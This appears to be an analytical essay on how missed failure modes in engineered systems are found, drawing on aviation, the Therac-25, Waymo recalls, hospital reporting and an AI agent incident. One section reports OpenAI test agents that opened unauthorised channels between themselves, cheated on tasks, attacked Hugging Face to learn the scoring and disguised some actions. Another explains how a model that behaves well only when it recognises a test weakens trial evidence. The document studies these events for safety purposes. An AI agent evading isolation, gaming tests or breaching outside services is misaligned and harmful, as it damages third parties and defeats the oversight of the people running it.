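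After flight tests during development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, which made any false activation more dangerous.

To prevent these crashes, Boeing needed a better estimate of how pilots behave when several alarms go off together, not a longer list of hazards. In December 2018, after the first crash, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on one, and the second crash came three months later. By then the failure mode was well known, but the FAA and Boeing had misjudged how long they could wait.

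### Epistemic accidents and Aloha Airlines flight 243

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, argues that some accidents would happen even if everyone involved did their job perfectly. In "737-Cabriolet" (2011), he uses the term "epistemic accident" for one that follows from a false belief that engineers had good reasons to hold at the time. Every test depends on a judgement about which features of the real world matter, and engineers can't test all of those judgements, so some false ones will survive.

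Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, in which small, ordinary faults combine in an unlucky way. The same combination will probably never recur, so engineers learn little from it. An epistemic accident reveals a false belief built into every aircraft of the same design. Engineers gain new knowledge by correcting that belief, and until they do, the accident is likely to happen again.

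Downer's example is Aloha Airlines flight 243. In April 1988 a 19-year-old Boeing 737 lost about 5.5 metres of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet above Hawaii. The escaping air swept a flight attendant out of the cabin, but the pilots landed with everyone else alive. Boeing had expected any crack in the skin to grow until it reached a reinforcing strap, where it would turn and open a small flap that released the pressure safely. Tests supported this. But on the Aloha aircraft the glue in a long joint had failed, and many tiny cracks had grown from neighbouring rivet holes. They joined into one long tear that the straps didn't stop. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, mostly short hops in salty air, while Boeing had designed the type for 75,000.

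The official investigation, by the National Transportation Safety Board, instead concluded in 1989 that the probable cause was Aloha's failure to detect the damage during maintenance. Boeing had known about problems with the glued joints since the early 1970s and had recommended inspections in 1987, but the regulator had made only some of them compulsory. By this account, the airline and the regulator knew about the failure mode, but their control for it failed.

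Both accounts can be right, because they concern different beliefs. Boeing reasonably but wrongly believed that the straps would stop a tear, while people had reason to doubt that the joints were sound. This is a weakness in Downer's category, since almost any accident will look epistemic to someone who picks out the right belief. Qantas flight 72 is arguably a better example. Airbus believed that no single faulty unit could push the nose down, and had a long analysis to support it. But the investigators thought a more systematic check would probably have shown this belief to be false, so it is debatable whether the accident was unavoidable in Downer's sense.

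In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer uses this idea to explain why airliners are so reliable. Like Littlewood and Strigini, he argues that testing can't support claims of such high reliability. In his account, airliners became reliable because manufacturers kept much the same basic design for decades, accumulated an enormous number of flight hours, investigated the accidents and corrected their mistaken beliefs one at a time. It follows that people shouldn't trust similar claims about a new technology without that history. The A330's 28 million hours fit this explanation well, as do the troubles that followed changes to the 737 and the A320.

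One objection is that airliners have become safer despite major changes, such as computers in the controls and composite materials in the wings. Airbus told the ATSB that its more complex types, including the A320 and A330, had a lower accident rate than earlier generations of aircraft. Downer can answer that manufacturers introduced these changes slowly, often after military aircraft had used them for years. But newer aircraft have also benefited from ground-proximity warnings, better crew training and better air traffic control, so comparing accident rates can't isolate the effect of either design stability or design change.

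Keeping a design unchanged also keeps its undiscovered flaws. The A330's filter stayed as it was for 16 years because nothing had gone wrong. Operating conditions can also change while a design stays the same. The Aloha aircraft was an old model doing a familiar job, but it had made more flights than Boeing had planned for.

### How long discovery takes

If a failure occurs once in 28 million flight hours and each aircraft flies 3,500 hours a year, it would take an average of 800 years to appear in a fleet of ten, eight years in a fleet of 1,000, and about 16 months in a fleet of 6,000. Installing new software on thousands of aircraft at once therefore reveals the failure sooner, but it also exposes thousands of crews and their passengers to it before anyone knows about it. Installation on so many aircraft may be why the A320 problem appeared "so soon after it was released", as Daniels puts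 it, although a more frequent failure would also appear sooner.

Medicine has better figures than aviation because regulators record when they approve a drug and when they issue a new warning. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third of them (71) were later withdrawn, given a new boxed warning (the agency's most serious kind) or named in a public safety notice. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years.

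*Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (2002), by Lasser, Allen and colleagues, covered 548 drugs approved between 1975 and 1999. Half of the new boxed warnings came within seven years of approval, while half of the withdrawals came within two. Withdrawals may have tended to come sooner because a severe and fairly common side effect is hard to miss once many people take a drug.

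These figures measure when a regulator acted, which may have been years after a patient was harmed and a doctor reported it. They also mix the four situations, since a new warning can cover a reaction that nobody had seen in the trials or one that the company had seen and thought too rare to matter. The median of 4.2 years applies only to drugs for which a problem was found, so it doesn't account for problems that nobody has found yet.

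### Failure modes found without an accident

People have found some failure modes in laboratories, in simulators and during inspections, before anyone was hurt. Others have appeared almost as soon as a system went into use.

| Failure mode | How people found it | Time in use |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787 loses all power from its generators | Laboratory testing | About three and a half years |
| A stranger reprogrammes an implanted heart defibrillator by radio | University research | About five years |
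| Brackets inside the wings of the Airbus A380 crack | Inspection during an unrelated repair | About four years |
| A processor fault in the 737 MAX moves the tail | Simulator session by the regulator's pilots | About two years |
| The Millennium Bridge in London sways sideways under walkers | Opening to the public | The first day |
| Reused guidance software shuts down on the Ariane 5 rocket | Loss of the first rocket | Less than a minute |

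In a 2015 directive, the Federal Aviation Administration reported that a counter in the 787's generator control software would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, and that all the generators could then shut down together. The counter probably measured time in hundredths of a second, because a common type of counter overflows at 2³¹, and 2³¹ hundredths of a second is about 248.6 days. No airline would normally leave an aircraft switched on for eight months, so the flaw could have stayed hidden for the type's whole life, although an engineer could have found it quickly by reading the code.

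In the defibrillator experiment, Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008) used radio equipment to change the settings of a device that had been on the American market since 2003. They were looking for what a hostile person might do rather than how a part might fail, and they could find out without any patient being harmed.

Failure modes can take years to appear in service if they are rare or need time to develop, as the cracks on the Aloha aircraft did. Others appear within days. The Millennium Bridge closed two days after it opened because the crowd walking across it fell into step with a slight sideways movement and amplified the movement, which its engineers hadn't expected.

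It is hard to say what share of missed failure modes people find before an accident. Investigators publish hundreds of pages on a crash, while a flaw found in a laboratory may get a two-page directive or a correction that no outsider hears about. Accident reports are therefore a biased sample, and anyone who reads only those will overestimate how often engineers learn about failure modes from accidents.

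Incidents contributed to several of the discoveries in the table. Engineers found the A380 cracks while repairing an aircraft damaged when an engine broke apart, and the regulator's pilots were testing the 737 MAX because two had crashed. After flight 72, Airbus reviewed how the A330's computers handled other measurements from the same units and found several more weaknesses. None of them was serious, and they would have mattered only when one of the three units was already out of action. Airbus found these weaknesses without another aircraft pitching down, but its engineers were looking for repeated spikes because flight 72 had pitched down.

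## What changes when behaviour is learned from data

Investigators could trace the A330's dive to the 1.2-second hold, a rule that somebody had written. Software trained on data contains few such rules. To build the warehouse robot's detection software, developers might collect 200,000 photographs, label the ones with a person in them, and let a training program adjust millions of numbers until the software's output matches the labels. The result may be very good at finding people, but engineers cannot learn how it identifies a person by reading the code. Driverless cars depend heavily on software made this way, and so do AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision.

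### Which premises grow stronger

The argument that absolute completeness cannot be verified rests partly on the premise that every description of a real system leaves something out. Learning strengthens only this premise, because a description of learned software leaves out more. The other premises apply equally to learned software and to a pressure tank.

The robot's brakes have a specification, such as a maximum stopping distance, and a tester can measure them against it. The detection software's only requirement is to report people, and nobody can define a person in terms of pixels, so the labelled photographs take the place of a definition. If none of them shows a worker carrying a mattress, the developers have specified nothing about that worker, and they may not realise it. Ladkin's method of proof in small steps also fails at the step from a person in the picture to a report from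 the software. The team can use more photographs to estimate how often that step holds, but they can't prove that it always does.

Public roads and the internet also contain far more than any description could cover, but that is because of where companies use learned systems, not because the systems learn. A learned system inside a sealed packing machine would have simple surroundings. The Millennium Bridge had no software, and its surroundings still surprised its engineers.

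Frequent updates add to the problem because a hazard analysis describes one version of a system. Programmers who change a conventional program can often show which functions the change could affect, but retraining a network can alter its response to any input, including ones it handled correctly before. If a company releases new software every few weeks, its analysis is always partly out of date.

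Trials can compensate for a poor description, but they lose some of their value if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a company gives a model 3,000 tasks, each with an opportunity to misbehave, and it takes none of them. By the 3/n formula, the 95 per cent upper limit on its misbehaviour rate is one in 1,000. Now suppose the model recognises 90 per cent of the tasks as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 tasks are evidence about real use, and the limit rises to one in 100. For a recognised share q, the limit is:

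3 / (n × (1 − q))

When q reaches 1, the trial gives no limit at all. The company doesn't know q, so it can't simply correct for it.

Learned systems have one practical advantage. Their makers often keep control of them after launch, record what they do, and can replace the software everywhere within days. This helps them find and repair a missed failure mode faster once the system is in use, but it doesn't help anyone verify the list of failure modes before launch.

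### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The car industry wrote ISO 21448, published in 2022, for dangers that arise when nothing has broken. A camera may work exactly as its makers intended and still be no use in low sun. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is safe. With school buses as the example, the four groups might contain:

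| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car waits for a bus with its red lights flashing | Low sun hides the flashing lights from the camera |
| **Unknown** | A bus has an unusual colour, and the car waits correctly although nobody tested this | The car waits, then works out that it is in the bus's way and drives on |

Engineers can deal with the low sun by improving the sensors or keeping the car off the road at certain hours, and then test the result. They can't write a test for the car that drives on because they haven't thought of that scenario. Under the standard, manufacturers must therefore search for unknown unsafe scenarios, for example through long drives on varied roads and simulations with random variations. They must then argue that the remaining risk is below a limit they set in advance. The driving distance for automatic emergency braking is one such argument. After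 launch, they must keep watching for new scenarios and respond to them.

Nobody has to show that the unknown unsafe group is empty, which would amount to absolute completeness. Requiring less than that seems right, but the sorting of scenarios applies to one version of the software. An update can turn a known safe scenario into an unknown unsafe one without changing the engineers' list. That appears to have happened at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company.

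### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars did stop, but in the autumn of 2025 some set off again too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. The cars already had features to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it off to clear the way.

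This is the reverse of the warehouse fire, because the cars passed the buses while trying not to block them. An analyst using STPA might have found this hazard by asking when an instruction to clear the way could be dangerous. But the instruction had apparently caused no trouble with buses before the update, so someone would have had to ask that question again for a change to prediction.

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then carried on, though the company only later identified this as the first known case. That same month, an Atlanta television station, WXIA-TV, showed a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives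 around a stopped school bus* (2025). During October, Waymo's engineers investigated the growing number of these events and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November.

So the company and outsiders both noticed the problem within weeks. It's hard to tell whether Waymo would have moved as fast without the publicity. On 3 December, the regulator, NHTSA, told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) that it wanted to establish the scope of the problem and find similar incidents. Waymo's safety board had decided the day before to recall the software in 3,067 cars, which was a formality because all of them already had the new version. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

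It is harder to tell whether the repair worked. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 illegal passes, and School Bus Fleet quotes the district as saying that five happened after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the repair failed, because Waymo was still installing the software until 17 November.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later, more informative case. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.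 The investigators haven't yet determined a probable cause, but this sequence differs from the one Waymo had repaired, and the car would still have passed the bus even if the new software worked perfectly.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after the repair. Waymo replied that it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). That is encouraging, but the event of 22 September 2025 didn't lead to a citation either, so the absence of citations can't show that the cars have stopped passing buses.

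### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Within a year, its cars had driven into construction zones on at least four days:

| Date in 2026 | Place | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | Cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones, six times in all | Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved its handling of closures |
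| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled the software in 3,871 cars |
| 5 November | Route 101, near Burlingame | Three cars entered an active closure | California barred Waymo from its freeways |

The April and May entries come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In it, Waymo wrote that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The new software was supposed to correct these faults and slow a car whenever it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made its remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported that freeway driving resumed on 25 June, starting in Phoenix.

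California's ban on Waymo freeway driving took effect six days after the date that Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives for the Route 101 incident. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the "recurring incursions" an imminent hazard to public safety. The department also considered a Waymo car that had apparently tried to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back traffic. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

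Any competent team would include roadworks in a list of freeway hazards, so the failures were mostly in the controls. The missed failure modes were the specific ways cars entered the roadworks, past a sign at a ramp in Phoenix and through a gap between cones near San Francisco. Outsiders can't tell whether the cars on Route 101 repeated one of these or entered some other way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a separate recall in May, of cars that detected a flooded lane on a faster road but responded too weakly, slowing down without stopping.

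### A good average with new failures inside it

In November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June. The company found that its cars had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, and companies can withhold parts of the crash reports that an outsider would use to check it. But the difference and the mileage are both so large that only a serious flaw in the comparison would reverse the result.

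This is consistent with the recalls. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180. If construction zones had added another ten, the reduction would have been 81 per cent instead of 82, and nobody would have detected a new failure mode from that change. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault, so that fault added nothing to the total.

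The average also combines many software versions and different kinds of road. Public freeway rides were available for only a few months of the period, so freeways probably account for a small share of the miles. The analysis is also much stronger on injuries than on deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would result in about three deaths in 270 million miles, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

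Because Waymo's cars share their software, the same error can occur in many of them, unlike an error by a single human driver. Seven cars mistook a gap in the cones for an open lane on the same day. This is a reason to examine failure modes separately even when the average safety record is good. The average still matters, because a regulator who took the cars off city streets over a bus violation might put passengers back into cars that injure people more often. California's order avoids that risk on city streets because it applies only to freeways.

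In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman argues that companies misuse the term "edge case" to suggest that an incident was too rare to matter. Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world. An edge case can also be a new combination of familiar things. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole, but with the construction worker, the car has to wait until the sign is turned around.

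Koopman sees two problems with collecting more data and retraining after each incident. There are too many edge cases to catch them all, and the retraining may not work. As an example of the second problem, he cites a report that Austin's school district tried without success to help train the cars to stop for its buses. He speculates that systems trained as a single network from camera to steering are especially hard to correct.

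In the meantime, he argues, remote assistants make the service viable. They can guard against hazards that nobody has listed, provided that the car requests help when it needs it, the assistant understands the scene and has the time and means to act, and the company keeps assistants' mistakes rare. In the January bus incident, an assistant gave a wrong answer. In the construction zones, a car that hadn't detected the zone would have had no reason to request help.

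This is a useful way to sort incidents, but Koopman's definition is too broad to explain them. He counts any mistake a car makes without an equipment defect as an edge case. That would include the original school bus fault, yet Waymo's engineers described it as a conflict between waiting for the bus and keeping out of its way. They worked that out within a few weeks. Hazard analysts can look for such conflicts before deployment, even when much of the software is learned.

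### A hazard analysis for an AI agent

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius did such an analysis for an imagined AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company. The agent can read and write files and use the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Other models and a human auditor check its work. Mylius looked for ways the agent could get confidential code out of the company. He noted that the leading AI companies' safety frameworks described workshops and expert discussions, but no systematic method for finding hazards.

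STPA suits this problem because analysts can treat the model as one controller among several, without knowing how it works inside. The company's security team might see an attempted theft but delay the shutdown because of pressure to finish a project. The agent might persuade the auditor that suspicious work is fine. Or it might store information in a place that its designers assumed it would use only for its task.

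Mylius tested the method on a published sketch of a safety case, not on a real system. The analysis started from 18 hazards, one of which was that the agent creates unauthorised communication channels. It excluded everything that happens before deployment, including testing.

### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, ten months after that analysis, OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised channel during a test. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research.

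OpenAI had meant the agents to be completely isolated from one another. But they all used the same internal service, which wasn't designed to keep users apart, and some agents worked out how to leave messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work and formed teams, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

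A second assumption, that the tasks could be done, had also failed. Some were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks were usually the ones that looked for a way to cheat. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. Many recognised that this was outside their task but joined in because they thought it would help the group. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had reached each answer, but OpenAI's version did not. The test itself seems to have encouraged the misconduct, so a model can behave worse in a test than in ordinary use, as well as better.

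The investigators found that agents can achieve things together that similar agents probably couldn't achieve alone, which tests of single agents would miss. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained actions that the agents had disguised. The examples they saw were small trials, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. In most investigations of aircraft and cars, investigators can assume that the machine didn't tamper with its own record, but they can no longer assume this about agents.

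The investigation did not cover several questions, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

As with Qantas flight 72, engineers had apparently guarded against the general problem but missed a route to it. Isolating the agents shows that OpenAI wanted to prevent communication. But isolation is also normal practice for keeping test results independent, so it doesn't prove that anyone had considered deliberate cooperation. Mylius had described the hazard, but for a deployed agent, with secret connections to outside services as the example. Anyone using that list to check a test would still have had to ask what the agents shared with one another.

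### If the first incident is a catastrophe

These lessons all came after something had gone wrong. But an incident report is no use if the first sign of a failure mode is a disaster that society can't recover from. Koopman makes a milder version of this point about cars, writing that aviation wouldn't have become so safe "by waiting for planes to crash before we fixed problems".

The usual reply is that smaller precursors come first. This is likely when luck separates a near miss from a disaster. Suppose each illegal pass of a school bus has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a child. On average, there will be 99 harmless passes before the first injury, which gives the company plenty of warning. But it has to act on the warning quickly. The schools in Austin and Atlanta have recorded 25 passes between them, and with those invented odds the chance that at least one would have hit a child is:

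1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22 per cent

In one of the Austin cases, a student was crossing the road at the time.

The cases support the reply insofar as they had precursors. Waymo had two sets of construction zone incidents before the November one, and reported no collisions in any of them. Wijk and colleagues cite OpenAI's account that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that a model first gained administrator access to the shared service on 26 June.

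They give much less support to the idea that precursors lead people to prevent later incidents. Waymo responded to the April and May incidents with restrictions, new software and a recall, but its cars still entered another closure. OpenAI's agents could still reach one another through the shared service in July, whether or not anyone had understood the earlier message boards by then.

These cases cannot refute the objection either. We can study them because the harm was limited, and if a failure began with a catastrophe, nobody would be able to add it to the list. Smaller precursors are also less likely if a failure appears only above some level of ability or when many copies of a model work together. If agents become better at altering their records, precursors may happen unnoticed. One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning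 shot and "might be the last one we get".

Companies that take this seriously have to limit the possible harm before they know what could cause it. Staged release limits the harm from cars, but it does less for agents with internet access, since these agents broke into another company before OpenAI had released them to anyone.

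## How an incident report reveals a missed failure mode

A company that limits the harm from its early failures has a chance to learn from them, but only if someone notices what went wrong and the news reaches the engineers. Suppose a fire alarm sounds in the warehouse one weekday afternoon. A packer heading for the exit finds two robots creeping along the aisle in front of her and has to squeeze past their shelving. The alarm turns out to be false. Her story has to get through seven steps to correct the hazard analysis, and it could stop at any of them:

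| Step | What should happen | How the information gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The packer realises that the robots could have trapped her | Everyone got out, so she thinks of it as a nuisance |
| Report | She tells the supervisor, who writes to the manufacturer | The form has boxes only for collisions and breakdowns |
| Group | The manufacturer matches her report with one from another site | The other site called it "aisle congestion" |
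| Find the cause | An engineer sees that slowing near people is wrong in a fire | The robots worked as designed, so the engineer closes the case |
| Update the log | The team adds "robot blocks an escape route" | The team treats it as a training problem at one site |
| Change the control | The robots clear the aisles when an alarm sounds | The change waits for a later software release |
| Check other systems | Teams working on other robots look for the same fault | They never hear about it |

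An incident report that reaches the team can lead it to correct more than one entry in the hazard analysis. Once the team has added alarms and exits to its description of the warehouse, it can also ask what the robots do in a power cut, or when paramedics need to get in.

### How much gets lost in hospitals

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has measured some of these losses. For its 2025 report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, investigators asked hospitals whether their own systems had picked up harm that the investigators had already identified among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans.

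Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 266 harm events, hospitals had captured 94 and missed 49 per cent. The investigators couldn't tell whether the rest had been captured. They had enough information to follow 48 of the captured events further. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these, and 11 led to a change such as new training or closer monitoring. If the other captured events fared the same way, only about 8 per cent of the harm events led to a change (94/266 × 11/48).

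Hospitals most often missed an event because staff didn't consider it harm. They were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones, so we can't assume that they capture the important cases. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals had passed on only 5 of the 15 captured events that federal or state rules required them to report.

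Some of these losses may not matter much for a hazard analysis. Hospitals said they skipped some investigations because the harm was a known side effect, or because staff had already found the cause and dealt with it. Those are sometimes good reasons, but an unknown failure can look just like a known side effect.

### Six overdoses from the Therac-25

In June 1985, a cancer patient in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the radiation machine had burned her. The technician said that wasn't possible. When her skin reddened, her doctor at first attributed the redness to her disease or a normal reaction to treatment. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with a typical dose of about 200.

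The machine was a Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced together its history from lawsuits and government files. Only eleven Therac-25s were in use. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave massive overdoses to six known patients, three of whom died from the effects.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays it needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, which struck a target and then passed through a filter that spread it out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the strong beam came on with the wrong equipment in place, the patient received a concentrated overdose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but AECL relied mostly on software for the Therac-25.

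AECL had analysed the machine with a fault tree in 1983. The tree gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. The report did not justify either number. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the analysis, so the fault tree listed the dangerous events but excluded a class of failure modes that could cause them.

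| Date | Hospital | What staff or patients noticed | AECL's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Sudden heat, then a burn | The beam could not have failed to spread |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | "No dose" on the display at each of five attempts; burning in the hip | Probably a faulty switch on the turntable |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Striped reddening on the hip | The machine could not have caused it |
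| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | "Malfunction 54" on the display; a feeling like an electric shock | An overdose was impossible; perhaps an electrical fault |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | "Malfunction 54" again; a burning face | A software fault, after the hospital had reproduced it |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | A striped burn on the chest | A different software fault |

While looking for a cause, the staff at Yakima learned that the patient slept with a heating pad. They X-rayed the pad, but its wires didn't match the stripes. AECL wrote that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage", although it knew about Hamilton. It had told customers that its repair after Hamilton made the machine safer by at least five orders of magnitude, and the Yakima physicist later gave this as a reason for not suspecting an overdose. AECL had been unable to reproduce the Hamilton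 failure and admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it couldn't be sure of the cause.

After the first overdose at Tyler, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without producing Malfunction 54. According to the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, they also said they knew of no other overdoses. The hospital put the machine back into service, and four days later it injured the second patient.

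Hager then stopped all treatment on the machine and worked through the events with the operator. She had treated both men and remembered exactly what she had typed. Each time she had entered "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electrons. After much trial and error, she and Hager found that the malfunction appeared only when they made the correction quickly. Hager had to practise before he was fast enough to reproduce it. An AECL engineer still couldn't do so until Hager told him the correction had to be quick.

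The fault worked like this:

1. The operator entered X-ray mode, and the software began setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. During those eight seconds the software paused several times, but it looked for changes to the prescription only in the first pause.
3. The operator switched to electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up.
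4. Another part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position, while the beam kept its X-ray settings.

Only fast typing could trigger this fault. The operator had become fast through experience that a factory tester might not have.

AECL sent its customers a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the switch. The letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and the FDA made the company send another. By then, users were learning about the accidents mainly from each other. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, heard about the fault and wondered whether his Therac-20 had it too. Its fuses and breakers had always tripped when a new class of students started, up to three times a week, and then stopped tripping for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing set off the same software fault. The independent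 circuits had stopped the beam every time, so the failure had looked like a nuisance.

The 1987 overdose at Yakima had a different cause. The software skipped its check of the turntable whenever a certain counter was zero, which happened on every 256th pass. The stripes on the patient's chest resembled the injury of the woman from 1985, so staff re-examined her. They found a chronic ulcer and dead tissue under the skin, and concluded that the machine had overdosed her too. A year earlier, they had recorded her injury as "cause unknown".

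### The close encounters near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided in midair over the Potomac near Washington, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. Before the collision, several organisations held records of close encounters in the same airspace.

The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river that crossed beneath the approach to runway 33. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at the maximum height of 200 feet over the eastern bank would have been about 75 feet below a landing aircraft, and closer if it strayed towards the airport. The FAA hadn't designed its helicopter routes to keep helicopters and landing aircraft apart, but three Army pilots told investigators they had assumed that the published heights ensured this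 separation.

The investigators found these encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport:

| Source | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports of close calls | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
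| Controllers' mandatory reports of close calls | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |

The largest figure isn't a count of near misses. Helicopter pilots near the airport routinely kept clear of airliners by sight, and the radar data don't show when they were doing so. The 85 closer encounters, about two a month, are harder to explain away. (The 85 pilot reports cover a different period, and the matching totals are a coincidence.)

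Below about 900 feet, the TCAS collision warning system doesn't instruct pilots to climb or descend, and the collision happened at roughly 300 feet. The airport's better-than-average rate of these instructions, 13.9 per 10,000 flights against 21.7 nationally, therefore didn't measure the risk at that height. TCAS does give a milder warning at lower heights, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport weren't set up to save it for later analysis.

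The FAA's air traffic organisation had the most data. One of its systems flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision. The NTSB found that the reviewers were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule. The FAA had another radar system that could count close encounters, but used it mainly to study efficiency. PSA saw its own pilots' reports but not the radar counts. The Army neither took part in the national programme for sharing such data nor asked the FAA for any. Helicopter crews often didn't know they had set off an airliner's alarm, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

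Yet some tower controllers had understood the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, they set up a working group, which proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4 and repeated the proposal in later years. Its members did not recall senior managers explaining why nothing happened. The group also asked for warnings about collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground. The FAA was supposed to review the chart every year but couldn't produce records of any reviews.

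So the near miss had already led people to identify a cause and propose a control. The FAA removed that part of the route just over six weeks after the collision, and nearly 12 years after the near miss. Without the managers' reasons, it is hard to say whether they thought the risk was small or never properly considered it.

### What a count of reports cannot show

If N events occur and people report a share p of them, the expected number of reports is N × p. A rise in reports can therefore mean that more events occurred or that people reported a larger share of them.

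In 2012, HHS OIG found that hospitals captured 14 per cent of harm events. In the newer study they captured between 35 and 51 per cent, depending on how unclear cases are counted. If the amount of harm had stayed the same, the number of recorded events would have risen to between 2.5 and 3.6 times its old level. A hospital board that saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that care had become much more dangerous.

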